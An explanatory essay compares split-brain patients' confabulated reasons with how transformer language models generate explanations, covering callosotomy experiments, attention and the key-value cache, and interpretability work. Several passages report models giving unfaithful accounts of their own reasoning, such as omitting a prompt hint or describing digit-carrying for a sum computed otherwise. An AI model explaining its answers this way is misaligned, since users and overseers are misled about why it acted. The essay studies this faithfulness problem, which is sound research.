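# Does anything in a transformer language model correspond to the cut in a split-brain patient?

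## The chicken-and-shovel experiment and how a language model writes an explanation

A split-brain patient has had a callosotomy, surgery that cuts all or part of the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons perform it to treat severe epilepsy by stopping seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. Psychologists who tested these patients found that some of them confidently gave a false reason for an action when information about the real cause had never reached the hemisphere that controls speech. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sometimes give false reasons for their answers, and writers on artificial intelligence have likened these to the patients' explanations. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on what produced the false reason in each case, which is unusually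 well understood for the patients.

### The experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from *The Integrated Mind* (1978), by Michael Gazzaniga, who had been testing split-brain patients since the early 1960s, and his student Joseph LeDoux. Their patient, whom they called P.S., was a right-handed boy whose seizures had returned when he was ten and resisted all treatment. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that surgeons cut his corpus callosum completely in January 1976.

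Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and chiefly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. An experimenter can therefore send a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side of the point where the patient is looking. Covering one eye would not work, because the operation spares the place where the optic nerves cross, so each eye still sends signals to both hemispheres. In the 1977 tests, P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a central dot while a slide projector with an electronic shutter showed him a word to the left or right of it for 100 to 150 milliseconds. This was too brief for him to turn his eyes and bring the word into the other half of his visual field.

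In the chicken-and-shovel test, the experimenters showed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to the cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel to match the snow. Each hand chose a card that fit the picture shown to the hemisphere controlling that hand.

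Then the experimenter asked P.S. why he had picked those cards. He could answer aloud only from his left hemisphere, which had received no information about the snow. He said that this was simple: the claw belonged with the chicken, and the shovel was for cleaning the shed where chickens are kept. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), which retells the test, observes that one would expect him to explain the chicken but have no explanation for the shovel.

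The experimenters knew that this reason was false because they had supplied the real one by showing a snow scene to his right hemisphere. The callosotomy had cut the main route between the hemispheres, although some deeper connections survive the operation. They also had evidence that such information stayed in the right hemisphere. In the 1977 tests, P.S. used Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, to spell apt answers to questions whose key words had gone to his right hemisphere, but he could not name the words on any of those trials. His left hemisphere had only the claw, the cards and the sight of his left hand pointing at a shovel to go on, and a dirty chicken shed explained these about as well as any story could.

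One could object that the left hemisphere might have steered the left hand to the shovel for the reason P.S. gave, since shovels do have something to do with chickens. Other tests are less open to this objection, because the patient followed an explicit command and then left it out of his explanation. P.S. could read with both hemispheres, and the experimenters flashed written commands to the right one. *A little history goes a long way*, a later history of consciousness research by LeDoux and his co-authors, recounts that when the command was "stand up", P.S. stood and explained that he had needed to stretch. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives a version in which the command is "walk" and the patient says he wanted a drink.

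### The interpreter

"Interpreter" is Gazzaniga's name for the left-hemisphere process that supplies reasons for the person's actions. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), he recalled that he and LeDoux were twenty-five years into the work before they asked patients "Why did you do that?" after a response with the left hand. The first patient dates from 1961 and the book from 1978, so the gap was seventeen years at most. In Big Think's *A Tale of Two Brains, Coherent and Unified*, he described to a lay audience a brain with perhaps thousands of separate systems driving behaviour, and a narrator that afterwards turns the behaviour into a coherent story.

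*A little history goes a long way* reports that the researchers used Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why a patient invents a reason. In this account, P.S. notices that his body has done something he did not initiate, the mismatch is unpleasant, and a reason relieves it. This part of the account probably carries over least well to a language model, because training a model to continue text plausibly is enough to make it produce a reason, without any discomfort.

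The same history calls the remark about stretching "pure confabulation" because the left hemisphere had no access to the instruction. A confabulation here is a sincere or fluent explanation that does not derive from the real cause. Such an explanation can still be true. A shovel suggests snow at least as readily as it suggests a shed, so P.S. might have said that the shovel was for clearing snow. That would still have been a confabulation, because he would have found the right connection only by luck.

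Gazzaniga also held that the interpreter is at work in everyone. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes his view that the operation only exposes the interpreter, which is hidden in an ordinary brain because the two hemispheres share information. Separate evidence supports the milder claim that people with intact brains get their own reasons wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions. A fluent false reason therefore doesn't prove that there is a cut. Because of the cut, P.S.'s interpreter lacked the real cause, but it produced a reason anyway. A language model might have something like the interpreter without anything like the cut.

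### How a transformer produces text

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and compute what is likely to come next. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while people use the model. It computes everything else afresh from the context, which is all the tokens available to it when it produces the next one.

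Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The software splits the question into tokens and gives each one a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a series of processing stages called layers, often several dozen of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector at "Dallas" encodes little more than the identity of that token. Later layers add whatever else the model computes.

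Most of what a layer does falls into two steps. Attention comes first: it is the operation by which a position draws information from itself and from earlier positions. From the vector at the current position the layer computes a query, which amounts to a description of what would be useful there. From the vector at each position so far it computes a key, which describes what that position has to offer, and a value, which holds the content. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the share of that position's value in a weighted average, and the layer adds this average to the residual stream at the current position. A position never draws on tokens that come after it. Next comes a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately and adds its own result. If *h* is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

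*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*h*″ = *h*′ + feedforward(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer.

In this way the model can build up something that appears nowhere in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 with this question about Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that this evidence is limited because the features belong to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original. But the original model itself answered "Sacramento", which is good reason to think that something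 standing for Texas was a step on the way to "Austin".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix of weights, and this yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and more concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens when lowered. As an invented example, suppose only three tokens had scores high enough to matter: 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "Dallas". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent.

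Once the network has computed the probabilities, the software around it picks a token at random according to them, which is called sampling, and adds it to the end of the context. The network then runs again to produce probabilities for the next token, and this repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its reply. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. New text does not change the vectors at earlier positions, so the software stores what later tokens will need from them in the key-value cache instead of computing it again.

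Before answering, many current models write a reasoning trace for their own use, which the user often does not see. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that these models run the same loop as any other language model, and that they write out their reasoning because training rewards it. The trace's tokens are added to the context like any other tokens.

### Asking the model why

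When the user types "Why?" after the model has answered "Austin", the software adds the question to the context and the loop starts again. The model might now write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The same weights that produced the answer produce this explanation, token by token, from a context that now includes the answer and the question. No separate component handles explanations the way the left hemisphere handles speech.

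The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, but the explanation comes from further forward passes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees that these passes use the representation that drove the answer. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. In the Dallas example, anybody who read the question and the word "Austin" could write the same explanation without knowing anything about the model's internals. The experiment with the Texas feature suggests that the explanation is true, but it doesn't show whether the model drew on the Texas step in writing it. P.S. could likewise have given a true explanation by making a lucky guess about snow.

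In a version closer to the test on P.S., the experimenters would replace Texas with California only while the model answers, then undo the swap and ask it why it said "Sacramento". They would know the real cause because they planted it. Even so, a reply that mentioned California would prove little, since the model could infer California from the word "Sacramento" in the context. A clean test needs a cause that nobody could guess from the text.

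Models do give false reasons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision, and that they sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined it. Why they fail is harder to establish. If a researcher changes something in the prompt and the answer changes, but the model's explanation never mentions the change, *What Would Falsify It?* points out that two accounts fit the transcript equally well. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used the altered feature, or it may have used the feature without mentioning it. More transcripts will not show which account is right, so the paper concludes that researchers have to examine the computation itself.

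*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that people who say language models cannot explain themselves are confusing explanation with tracing a mechanism. On this account, people and models both explain an answer by giving reasons that would make sense of it if true, without listing the neurons or activations involved. This seems right as a description of everyday explanation, but P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed also fits it, since a dirty shed would make sense of a shovel. He could have given a better explanation without tracing any mechanism by saying "I saw snow", provided that he said it because the snow scene had influenced what he said. To tell whether an explanation was cut off from the cause of the answer, one has to find out whether that cause had any influence on the words of the explanation.

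*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* compares a language model to Gazzaniga's interpreter and calls the analogy speculative. It suggests that because a transformer does much of its work in parallel but produces words one after another, the orderly narrative may hide what the model computed. The analogy does not involve a cut, and it is hard to see where one would be in a transformer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares transformers with a theory that the brain consists of many specialised processors working largely in isolation, and finds no obviously separable input processors in the transformer.

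The false reason that P.S. gave has a known anatomical cause. The path that would normally have carried information about the snow scene to the hemisphere that spoke was gone, which is an anatomical disconnection. A transformer has no callosum, but in some circumstances there may be no path from the cause of an answer to the later explanation. A path could also exist without the relevant information travelling along it, or the information could arrive and have no effect on the words. Either case would be a functional disconnection, which a diagram of the model's connections would not show.

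## What callosotomy cuts and what it leaves connected

The callosum was the main route between P.S.'s hemispheres, but other routes survived the surgery. Neuroscientists disagree about how much information those routes can carry. This matters for the comparison with language models because looking for a counterpart to the cut requires knowing what the cut stops.

### Routes that survive the operation

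The corpus callosum contains about 200 million nerve fibres, according to Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025). It is the largest of several commissures, bundles of fibres that join corresponding structures on the two sides of the brain. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note in *Split-Brain* that surgeons cut all the commissures in some split-brain patients and only the callosum in others. Both operations leave the structures beneath the cortex in place, including the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both.

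Most patients cannot tell whether two pictures are the same when one appears on each side of the point they are looking at. But they can judge whether two slanted line segments, one on each side, would join up if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession on opposite sides seem to move. According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested so far could detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and indicate where it was, using either hand or speech. When patients in the early studies said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may therefore have meant that they could not identify or name what was there.

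Some of this information probably crosses below the cortex. Touching one side of the trunk near the midline activates touch areas in both hemispheres of these patients. The review describes a study in which Uddin and colleagues scanned a patient with all the major commissures cut. They found that activity in at least two pairs of matching left and right regions still rose and fell together to a normal degree.

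A patient can also seem to pass information between the hemispheres when none has crossed. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side, but less over the hand and fingers. If a patient points correctly with the right hand to something that appeared on the left, the right hemisphere may have moved the right arm. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, J.W., whose hemispheres received the words "bow" and "arrow" separately. His left hand drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the two words. But with "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog, so apparently each hemisphere had contributed its own drawing. De Haan and colleagues consider the extent of this same-side control unsettled because nobody has shown that a hemisphere can purposefully guide the hand on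 its own side without help.

In cross-cueing, one hemisphere produces behaviour that the other can perceive, so information passes between them through the body or the outside world. A patient called Joe learned to do this openly. Experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he guessed aloud what it was while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. He eventually reached the right digit. This looks like two parties exchanging messages, although Joe may have known the digit all along and needed the guessing and pointing only to find the word for it.

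Cross-cueing can be much harder to spot. Volz and colleagues describe experiments from 1971 in which Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed one of two possible numbers to either side. Patients L.B. and C.C. could name numbers on the left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. L.B. could also name any number from 2 to 9, and his delay grew steadily with the size of the number. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". It is still unclear whether he knew when to stop because of slight muscle movements or a route inside the brain.

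L.B.'s method depended on knowing the possible answers in advance. A signal that means only "stop here" is enough to pick one number out of eight. The same kind of signal would not have helped P.S. name a snow scene, because he had no list of possible scenes to run through.

### The dispute over Pinto's patients

Textbooks long stated that a split-brain patient can respond to something in the left visual field only with the left hand, and to something in the right visual field only with the right hand or in speech. According to the Oxford University Press blog (2017), this claim rested on qualitative observations, which could not show whether the effect was absolute or just large.

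In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested the rule on two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. They varied the side on which a stimulus appeared and whether the patient answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. If the rule were right, patients would do well with the left hand and badly with speech for stimuli on the left, and the reverse for stimuli on the right. Neither patient showed this pattern. Both recognised the location, orientation and identity of stimuli well above chance throughout the visual field, whichever way they answered. The way they answered also made no difference on trials where they reported feeling sure.

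The patients still could not compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field, so something remained split. Their performance also depended on which side the stimulus was on. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was much better at matching pictures on the left and at attaching verbal labels to pictures on the right, regardless of how the patient responded.

Pinto, de Haan and Lamme conclude from results like these that a split brain produces one conscious agent who experiences two unintegrated streams of information (*The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, 2017). Volz and colleagues think it more likely that each hemisphere has its own conscious stream. In the joint review, twelve researchers agreed that the evidence could not settle this question. We can judge a patient's explanation without settling it, but we do need to know whether the patients could say aloud what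 had appeared on the left. If they could, then information about it had reached the hemisphere that speaks, and a patient in P.S.'s position might have been able to say "snow".

The two groups describe the same experiments differently. Pinto, Neville and colleagues report that patients could identify a stimulus with every kind of answer. Volz and colleagues reply that the patient could report where a stimulus was but not what it was when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere. They had expected this, because a small eye movement can convey a location far more easily than an object's identity. But they also acknowledge that patients gave accurate spoken answers about stimuli on the left in several of the experiments, and that control of the arms cannot explain speech. They suspect that those answers came from cross-cueing among a few known alternatives, and they object that the study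 gave no reaction times for speech, the measure that had revealed L.B.'s cross-cueing.

Pinto and colleagues argued against cross-cueing because patients were not significantly slower to indicate a location when the stimulus and the responding hand were on opposite sides. They should have been slower if a cue had to pass between the hemispheres first. Volz and colleagues answer that these patients had had many years to practise, so their cues might have become almost as fast as direct transfer. This makes cross-cueing difficult to refute by timing alone, since a delay would support it and practice could explain the absence of one. Volz and colleagues suggest better tests, such as recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout the task. Until someone runs them on these patients, the spoken answers are good evidence that information passed between the hemispheres, but poor evidence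 of how it did so.

### When a centimetre of callosum remains

In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in newer patients when surgeons leave some of the callosum in place. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to measure how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. According to Petrova, the study compared six adult patients at rest with 100 healthy adults. Four of the patients had complete cuts. Another had kept about 62 per cent of the callosum. The last, B.T., had lost about 90 per cent and kept a strip roughly a centimetre wide at the very back, in the part called the splenium.

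In the four patients with complete cuts, coordination between the hemispheres had largely broken down. In the other two, it looked nearly normal. Anatomists had thought that each stretch of the callosum serves the regions nearest to it, so B.T., who had a centimetre left, should have kept the exchange of visual information and lost most of the rest. CRC 1451 (2025), a research centre in Cologne, concludes that the finding refutes a strict correspondence between structure and function, but one patient is limited evidence for such a general conclusion.

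Correlated activity does not show that any particular piece of information got across, and for that the behavioural tests are more useful. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared B.T. with three patients who had complete cuts. These are the scores on tasks where information had to pass from one hemisphere to the other:

| Task | B.T. (partial cut) | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
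|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying how many fingers appeared on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no result |
| Showing on one hand where the other had felt a touch | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an unseen object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The patients with complete cuts did well on the versions that needed only one hemisphere. T.J., for example, located all 26 touches when she answered with the hand that had felt them. She attempted only one object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there, although she had no trouble locating touches on that hand.

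Bekir and colleagues count all three complete cases as disconnected because their scores on the crossed tasks did not differ significantly from chance. This is a weak criterion with so few trials. N.R. named three of five objects he felt with his left hand, and someone guessing with a one-in-five chance on each would do that well only about 6 per cent of the time. He may have been guessing, or some information may have been crossing between the hemispheres.

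The patients also differed in time since surgery, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the extent of the cut. B.T. was first tested almost six years after surgery, N.R. after six months, L.J. after 26 months and T.J. after 34 months. Some earlier patients who had kept only the splenium showed partial losses when tested within six months of surgery, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that B.T.'s brain reorganised itself around the remaining fibres. They also present their results as evidence against Pinto's. But Pinto's patients were many years past surgery, and de Haan and colleagues had already suggested that patients might gradually learn to use the surviving routes, so both sets of results could be right about the patients they describe.

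All four patients had intact routes below the cortex and intact smaller commissures, but these did not restore normal performance in the three with complete cuts. In B.T., a tenth of the callosum was enough for everything the experimenters tested. The proportion of connections cut is therefore a poor guide to what information can still cross between the hemispheres. That depends on whether a remaining route carries the particular information.

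### Four conditions for a cut-off explanation

Four things were true of P.S. when he explained the shovel, and together they give "cut off from the cause" a meaning that can apply to other systems:

1. Something in the system represented the cause.
2. That representation steered the act.
3. No path carried it to the part that speaks.
4. The part that speaks registered the act and gave a reason anyway.

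P.S.'s answers in Scrabble letters are evidence, independent of his speech, that the representation existed. Without such evidence, an investigator could not tell whether the cause failed to reach speech or the system never registered it.

A brain can register a picture without the picture influencing what the person does next, so evidence that P.S. registered the snow scene is not enough to show that it influenced his choice. His choice of a matching card is evidence that it did. But J.W.'s drawings suggest that both hemispheres can influence what one hand does, so knowing which hand moved is not enough to identify which hemisphere made the choice.

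P.S.'s hemispheres were still connected, so the condition of a missing path can require only that no remaining connection carried information about the snow. Even this is slightly too strong, because his left hemisphere saw him point at a shovel, which was itself a cue to the snow. The condition therefore has to make an exception for anything an onlooker could have inferred from watching him point. A functional disconnection does not meet this condition, which makes the comparison with P.S. looser.

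A missing path does not always lead a patient to invent a reason. T.J. denied feeling anything in her left hand, which was a false report but not an explanation of an act. P.S., by contrast, accepted that he had chosen the shovel and gave a reason for it.

T.J. also gave a false reason that fails most of these conditions. Bekir and colleagues asked her to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She could not even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed five of six patterns with her left hand. The experimenters attributed her remark to the interpreter, though they call the observation anecdotal. Her left hemisphere controls both speech and the right hand, so the same hemisphere gave the reason and struggled with the task. It apparently lacked a skill that her right hemisphere had. Her right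 hand was not steered by a hidden representation that failed to reach speech, as P.S.'s hand was by the snow scene. A split-brain patient can therefore give a false reason that the cut does not explain in the way it explains the shovel.

### Where writers on language models place the cut

The boldest version of the comparison, found in online discussion, treats every individual language model as a split-brain patient. On this view, a model produces invented answers because it has one stream of reasoning and no second one to check it, much as the left hemisphere is cut off from the right. The proposed remedy is to connect it to another model that checks its output first. This argument supports only the last of the four conditions, and only loosely, because models do produce confident accounts without a proper basis. It assumes that the output was cut off from something. When a model invents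 an answer to a question that its training did not cover, the correct answer may not be anywhere in the model, whereas P.S.'s right hemisphere had received the snow scene. A second model might catch the error, but that would not show that the first had been missing a callosum, since a human editor might catch it too.

Kristina Šekrst makes a more careful case in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. She compares a model that answers a question because of a hint in the prompt, then writes out a clean derivation that never mentions the hint, to a patient whose right hemisphere acts while the left one narrates. She calls the two structurally analogous. The cut would run between the internal states that produce the answer and the model's written reasoning. She argues for the first two conditions using circuit tracing, a method of mapping which internal features influence which others. The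 written derivation shows that the model gives a reason anyway.

Šekrst's argument is weakest on the absence of a path. The hint stays in the context, so the model can still draw on it while writing the derivation, whereas P.S.'s left hemisphere never saw the snow scene. Šekrst also discusses concept injection, in which researchers add a vector that stands for a known concept to a model's internal states. Some models can occasionally name the concept. She describes this as genuine access mixed with confabulation and identifies the mixture with Gazzaniga's interpreter. But if a model can sometimes report such a state, some path leads from the state to its words.

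The appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* makes a speculative split-brain comparison that places the gap between a model's parallel computation and its sequential text. One of the paper's examples, again from Lindsey and colleagues, is the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku found the answer partly with features that work like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Tracing the features supports the claim that an internal process steered the answer, and the model plainly gave an explanation that leaves that process out.

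The paper suggests that a short explanation can convey only one of many simultaneous processes, so most of them drop out. It does not argue that no path led from the lookup features to the reply. The limit it describes would be a bottleneck, and a narrow connection can still carry what a task needs, as B.T.'s centimetre of callosum shows. To show that a model's explanation was cut off in P.S.'s sense, one would have to establish that the process that mattered failed to get through.

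Šekrst and Geld discuss a system with a real physical division, the natural language autoencoder. It uses a modified copy of a language model, the verbalizer, to describe the internal states of the original model. The verbalizer receives a single vector from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and writes a few short fragments about it. Another modified copy tries to rebuild the vector from those fragments, and training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original one. In the systems they discuss, the rebuilt vectors capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

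They object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a vector but wrong about what the vector does. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the vector, in which case training never checks the second. Šekrst and Geld cite the story of the chicken and the shovel as one of several precedents for fluent but unreliable self-description, alongside experiments in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

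They don't claim that the verbalizer meets all four conditions, and it clearly doesn't. They don't take the steering for granted, because they insist that only an intervention, such as replacing the Texas feature in the Dallas example, can show what a state contributes to an answer. They also accept that the state causes the description, so a path exists. P.S.'s left hemisphere knew of the act but not its cause, whereas the verbalizer receives an internal state but has information about the conversation and the model's answer only as far as that one vector encodes them. It has to fill in the rest from its training, which began with summaries that yet another model had written about what the original might be thinking.

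## Tracing the paths from an earlier answer to a later explanation

P.S. could not explain that he chose the shovel because of the snow, since no remaining connection carried information about the snow to the hemisphere that spoke. An investigator can tell from a transformer's design, before running any experiments, whether it has a connection from an answer to a later explanation. In the standard design, the explanation can draw on both the words of the answer and the vectors that the software stored while the model was answering.

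### What each layer stores

Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head is one copy of the attention step with its own weights, so different heads can pick up different things from the same text. In a given head, position *i* has a query *q*ᵢ, and every position *j* up to and including *i* has a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The head computes

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₚ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₚ / √*d*)

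*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *d* is the number of entries in a key and both sums run over positions 1 to *i*. The first line gives each position's weight in the average that the second line computes. The layer then combines the results of its heads and adds them to the residual stream.

The key-value cache holds the keys and values for every head in every layer at every position so far. It leaves out the queries because each query is used only at the position that computed it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves layer by layer that new text leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, because attention at an earlier position gives zero weight to anything that comes later and every other operation works on one position at a time.

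The model can therefore read the same keys and values that it computed when it answered, even if its explanation begins 500 tokens later. The ones it computed while producing the word "Austin" are at the token just before it, because the model scored "Austin" from the vector at that token. It computed the vectors at "Austin" itself only afterwards, when it processed that word to choose the next one.

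### The route only leads upward

In a model with layers 1 to *L*, let *h*ᵢᵏ be the vector that leaves layer *k* at position *i*. Layer *k* computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, *h*ᵢᵏ⁻¹. A later position *j* reads these keys and values in its own layer *k*, and what it reads first affects *h*ⱼᵏ. The state that enters layer *k* at an earlier position is therefore available to every later position, but only from layer *k* upward. The last layer's output, *h*ᵢᴸ, doesn't enter another layer, so the model caches no keys or values computed from it and uses it only to score the next token.

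Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that this is odd for a model that writes one token at a time. When the model starts on a new token, it has already computed the top-layer states of all earlier tokens, but its lower layers cannot use them.

In a model with 80 layers, a state that leaves layer 20 at the answer can still pass through 60 layers at a later position, while a state that leaves layer 78 can pass through only two. The number of layers left does not grow at later positions, because any position in between can only pass the state on at the same layer or a higher one. Every token of the explanation can read the state, but with the same number of layers left each time.

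Fan and colleagues showed the effect of this limit by having small models read simple computer programs of 100 statements and report the values of their variables. Each time a statement changes a variable, a transformer has to combine the old value with the change, and the result appears one layer further up, so after enough changes it runs out of layers. With three variables, a four-layer transformer was right 33.7 per cent of the time, and doubling the number of layers raised this only to 47.4 per cent. A modified transformer in which every layer could read a blend of all the layers' earlier states was right 99.1 per cent of the time.

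Larger models face the same limit on ordinary questions. To answer the question about Dallas, a model has to identify Texas early enough to have layers left for finding its capital. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues on similar questions that models got wrong because the first step finished too late. Copying the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of these failures, which shows that the model had found the intermediate result but too late to use it. An explanation could fail in the same way if the relevant state formed too late for the remaining layers to turn it into words. There may be fewer usable layers than the total suggests. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model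 while it processed earlier text, and signs that the model had detected the concept appeared at the later answer only from about layer 48.

Only the sampled token carries information from later layers back to earlier ones. It enters at the first layer of the next position and can influence every layer there. When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" in its reasoning trace, that result becomes available at the first layer of the following position, regardless of the layer where it formed. Without such a trace, the model has to produce its explanation from the answer's token and from earlier internal states that it can read only at the same layer or higher.

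The last layer's output is not stored, but this matters less than it might seem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that abstract concepts give way in the final layers to representations of the next word, so most of what is lost concerns a token that the context will soon contain anyway. Information about the runner-up, for example, does disappear. In the invented example with "Austin" at 86.7 per cent and "Houston" at 11.7, the final scores show how close "Houston" came, but the text contains only "Austin". A model asked whether it nearly gave a different answer would have to rely on whatever lower layers had already encoded about the alternatives, or process the question again.

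The standard transformer design has this limit, but not every language model does. Tirosh and colleagues built a transformer called LIFT that feeds the token it chose, along with its 1,024 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, into the bottom of the next position. They tested two-layer versions on tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary transformer did no better than chance from 12 rearrangements on, even with eight times the training. LIFT, after learning from a recurrent model, was still right 96 per cent of the time at 32. A model like this could pass the near miss with "Houston" straight to the next position. The largest LIFT model they trained has only about a billion parameters, but anyone who judges an explanation by the layer-order limit should first check that the model has this limit.

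### How much a position can pass on

The two routes differ enormously in size. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. It has 80 layers, and its residual stream has 8,192 numbers at each position. Its 64 attention heads therefore work with 128 numbers each. To save memory, groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves eight sets per layer:

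8 × 128 = 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer

80 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 163,840 stored numbers per token

The token is one of 128,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17, and only when all the possibilities are equally likely. The stored numbers usually take 16 bits each, so the cache can hold about 2.6 million bits for the same position.

Much of this room probably goes to near-duplicates, because each layer only adds to a vector that mostly stays the same. The keys also mainly determine where attention goes. The content comes through the values, and a single layer's values have an eighth as many numbers as the residual stream, so no one layer can pass on everything in the vector, although different layers can pass on different parts. Even allowing generously for these limits, the 163,840 stored numbers could easily convey far more about how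 the model arrived at "Austin" than the word itself can.

### Counting the paths

A writer who goes by janus has argued from the number of available routes that language models can, in principle, report on their earlier internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise the post, "How information flows through transformers" (2025), in a document that they gave to a model as part of a prompt. Information can move up through the layers at one position, or across to later positions at one layer, and it can make these moves in any order. To get *n* layers up and *m* positions along, it needs *n* upward moves and *m* sideways ones, so the number of distinct paths is

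C(*m* + *n*, *n*) = (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

A path that climbs 3 layers and crosses 4 positions takes seven moves, three of them upward, so there are C(7, 3) = 35 possible paths. One crosses all four positions and then climbs, another climbs first and then crosses, and the other 33 mix the two kinds of move. For 20 layers and 20 positions, there are about 138 billion paths.

It is wrong to call such reports architecturally impossible, as janus concludes. But a single path is enough to show this, and the number of paths adds little. An untrained transformer with random weights has exactly as many paths as a trained one, and it will not produce a useful report. The formula counts the places where information could pass but leaves out the attention weights, which determine how much of a value goes from one position to another. If a head gives the answer's position a weight of 0.001, that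 position's value makes up a thousandth of the head's weighted average.

The paths also aren't independent, because all 35 begin at the same stored state and end at the same later one. They can carry that state in differently processed forms, which may protect it against loss, but together they can't deliver anything that wasn't in it. No path leads down to a lower layer, so if producing the explanation requires the state below the layer where it formed, upward and sideways moves can't get it there.

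Two results give reason to expect some information to be lost along the way. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that for certain pairs of different inputs, the vectors at the last position can be arbitrarily close. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so two such vectors may be impossible to tell apart in practice. The paper also shows that a transformer can lose sensitivity to particular input tokens. These results show that such losses can happen, but not how often they affect something a person would want explained.

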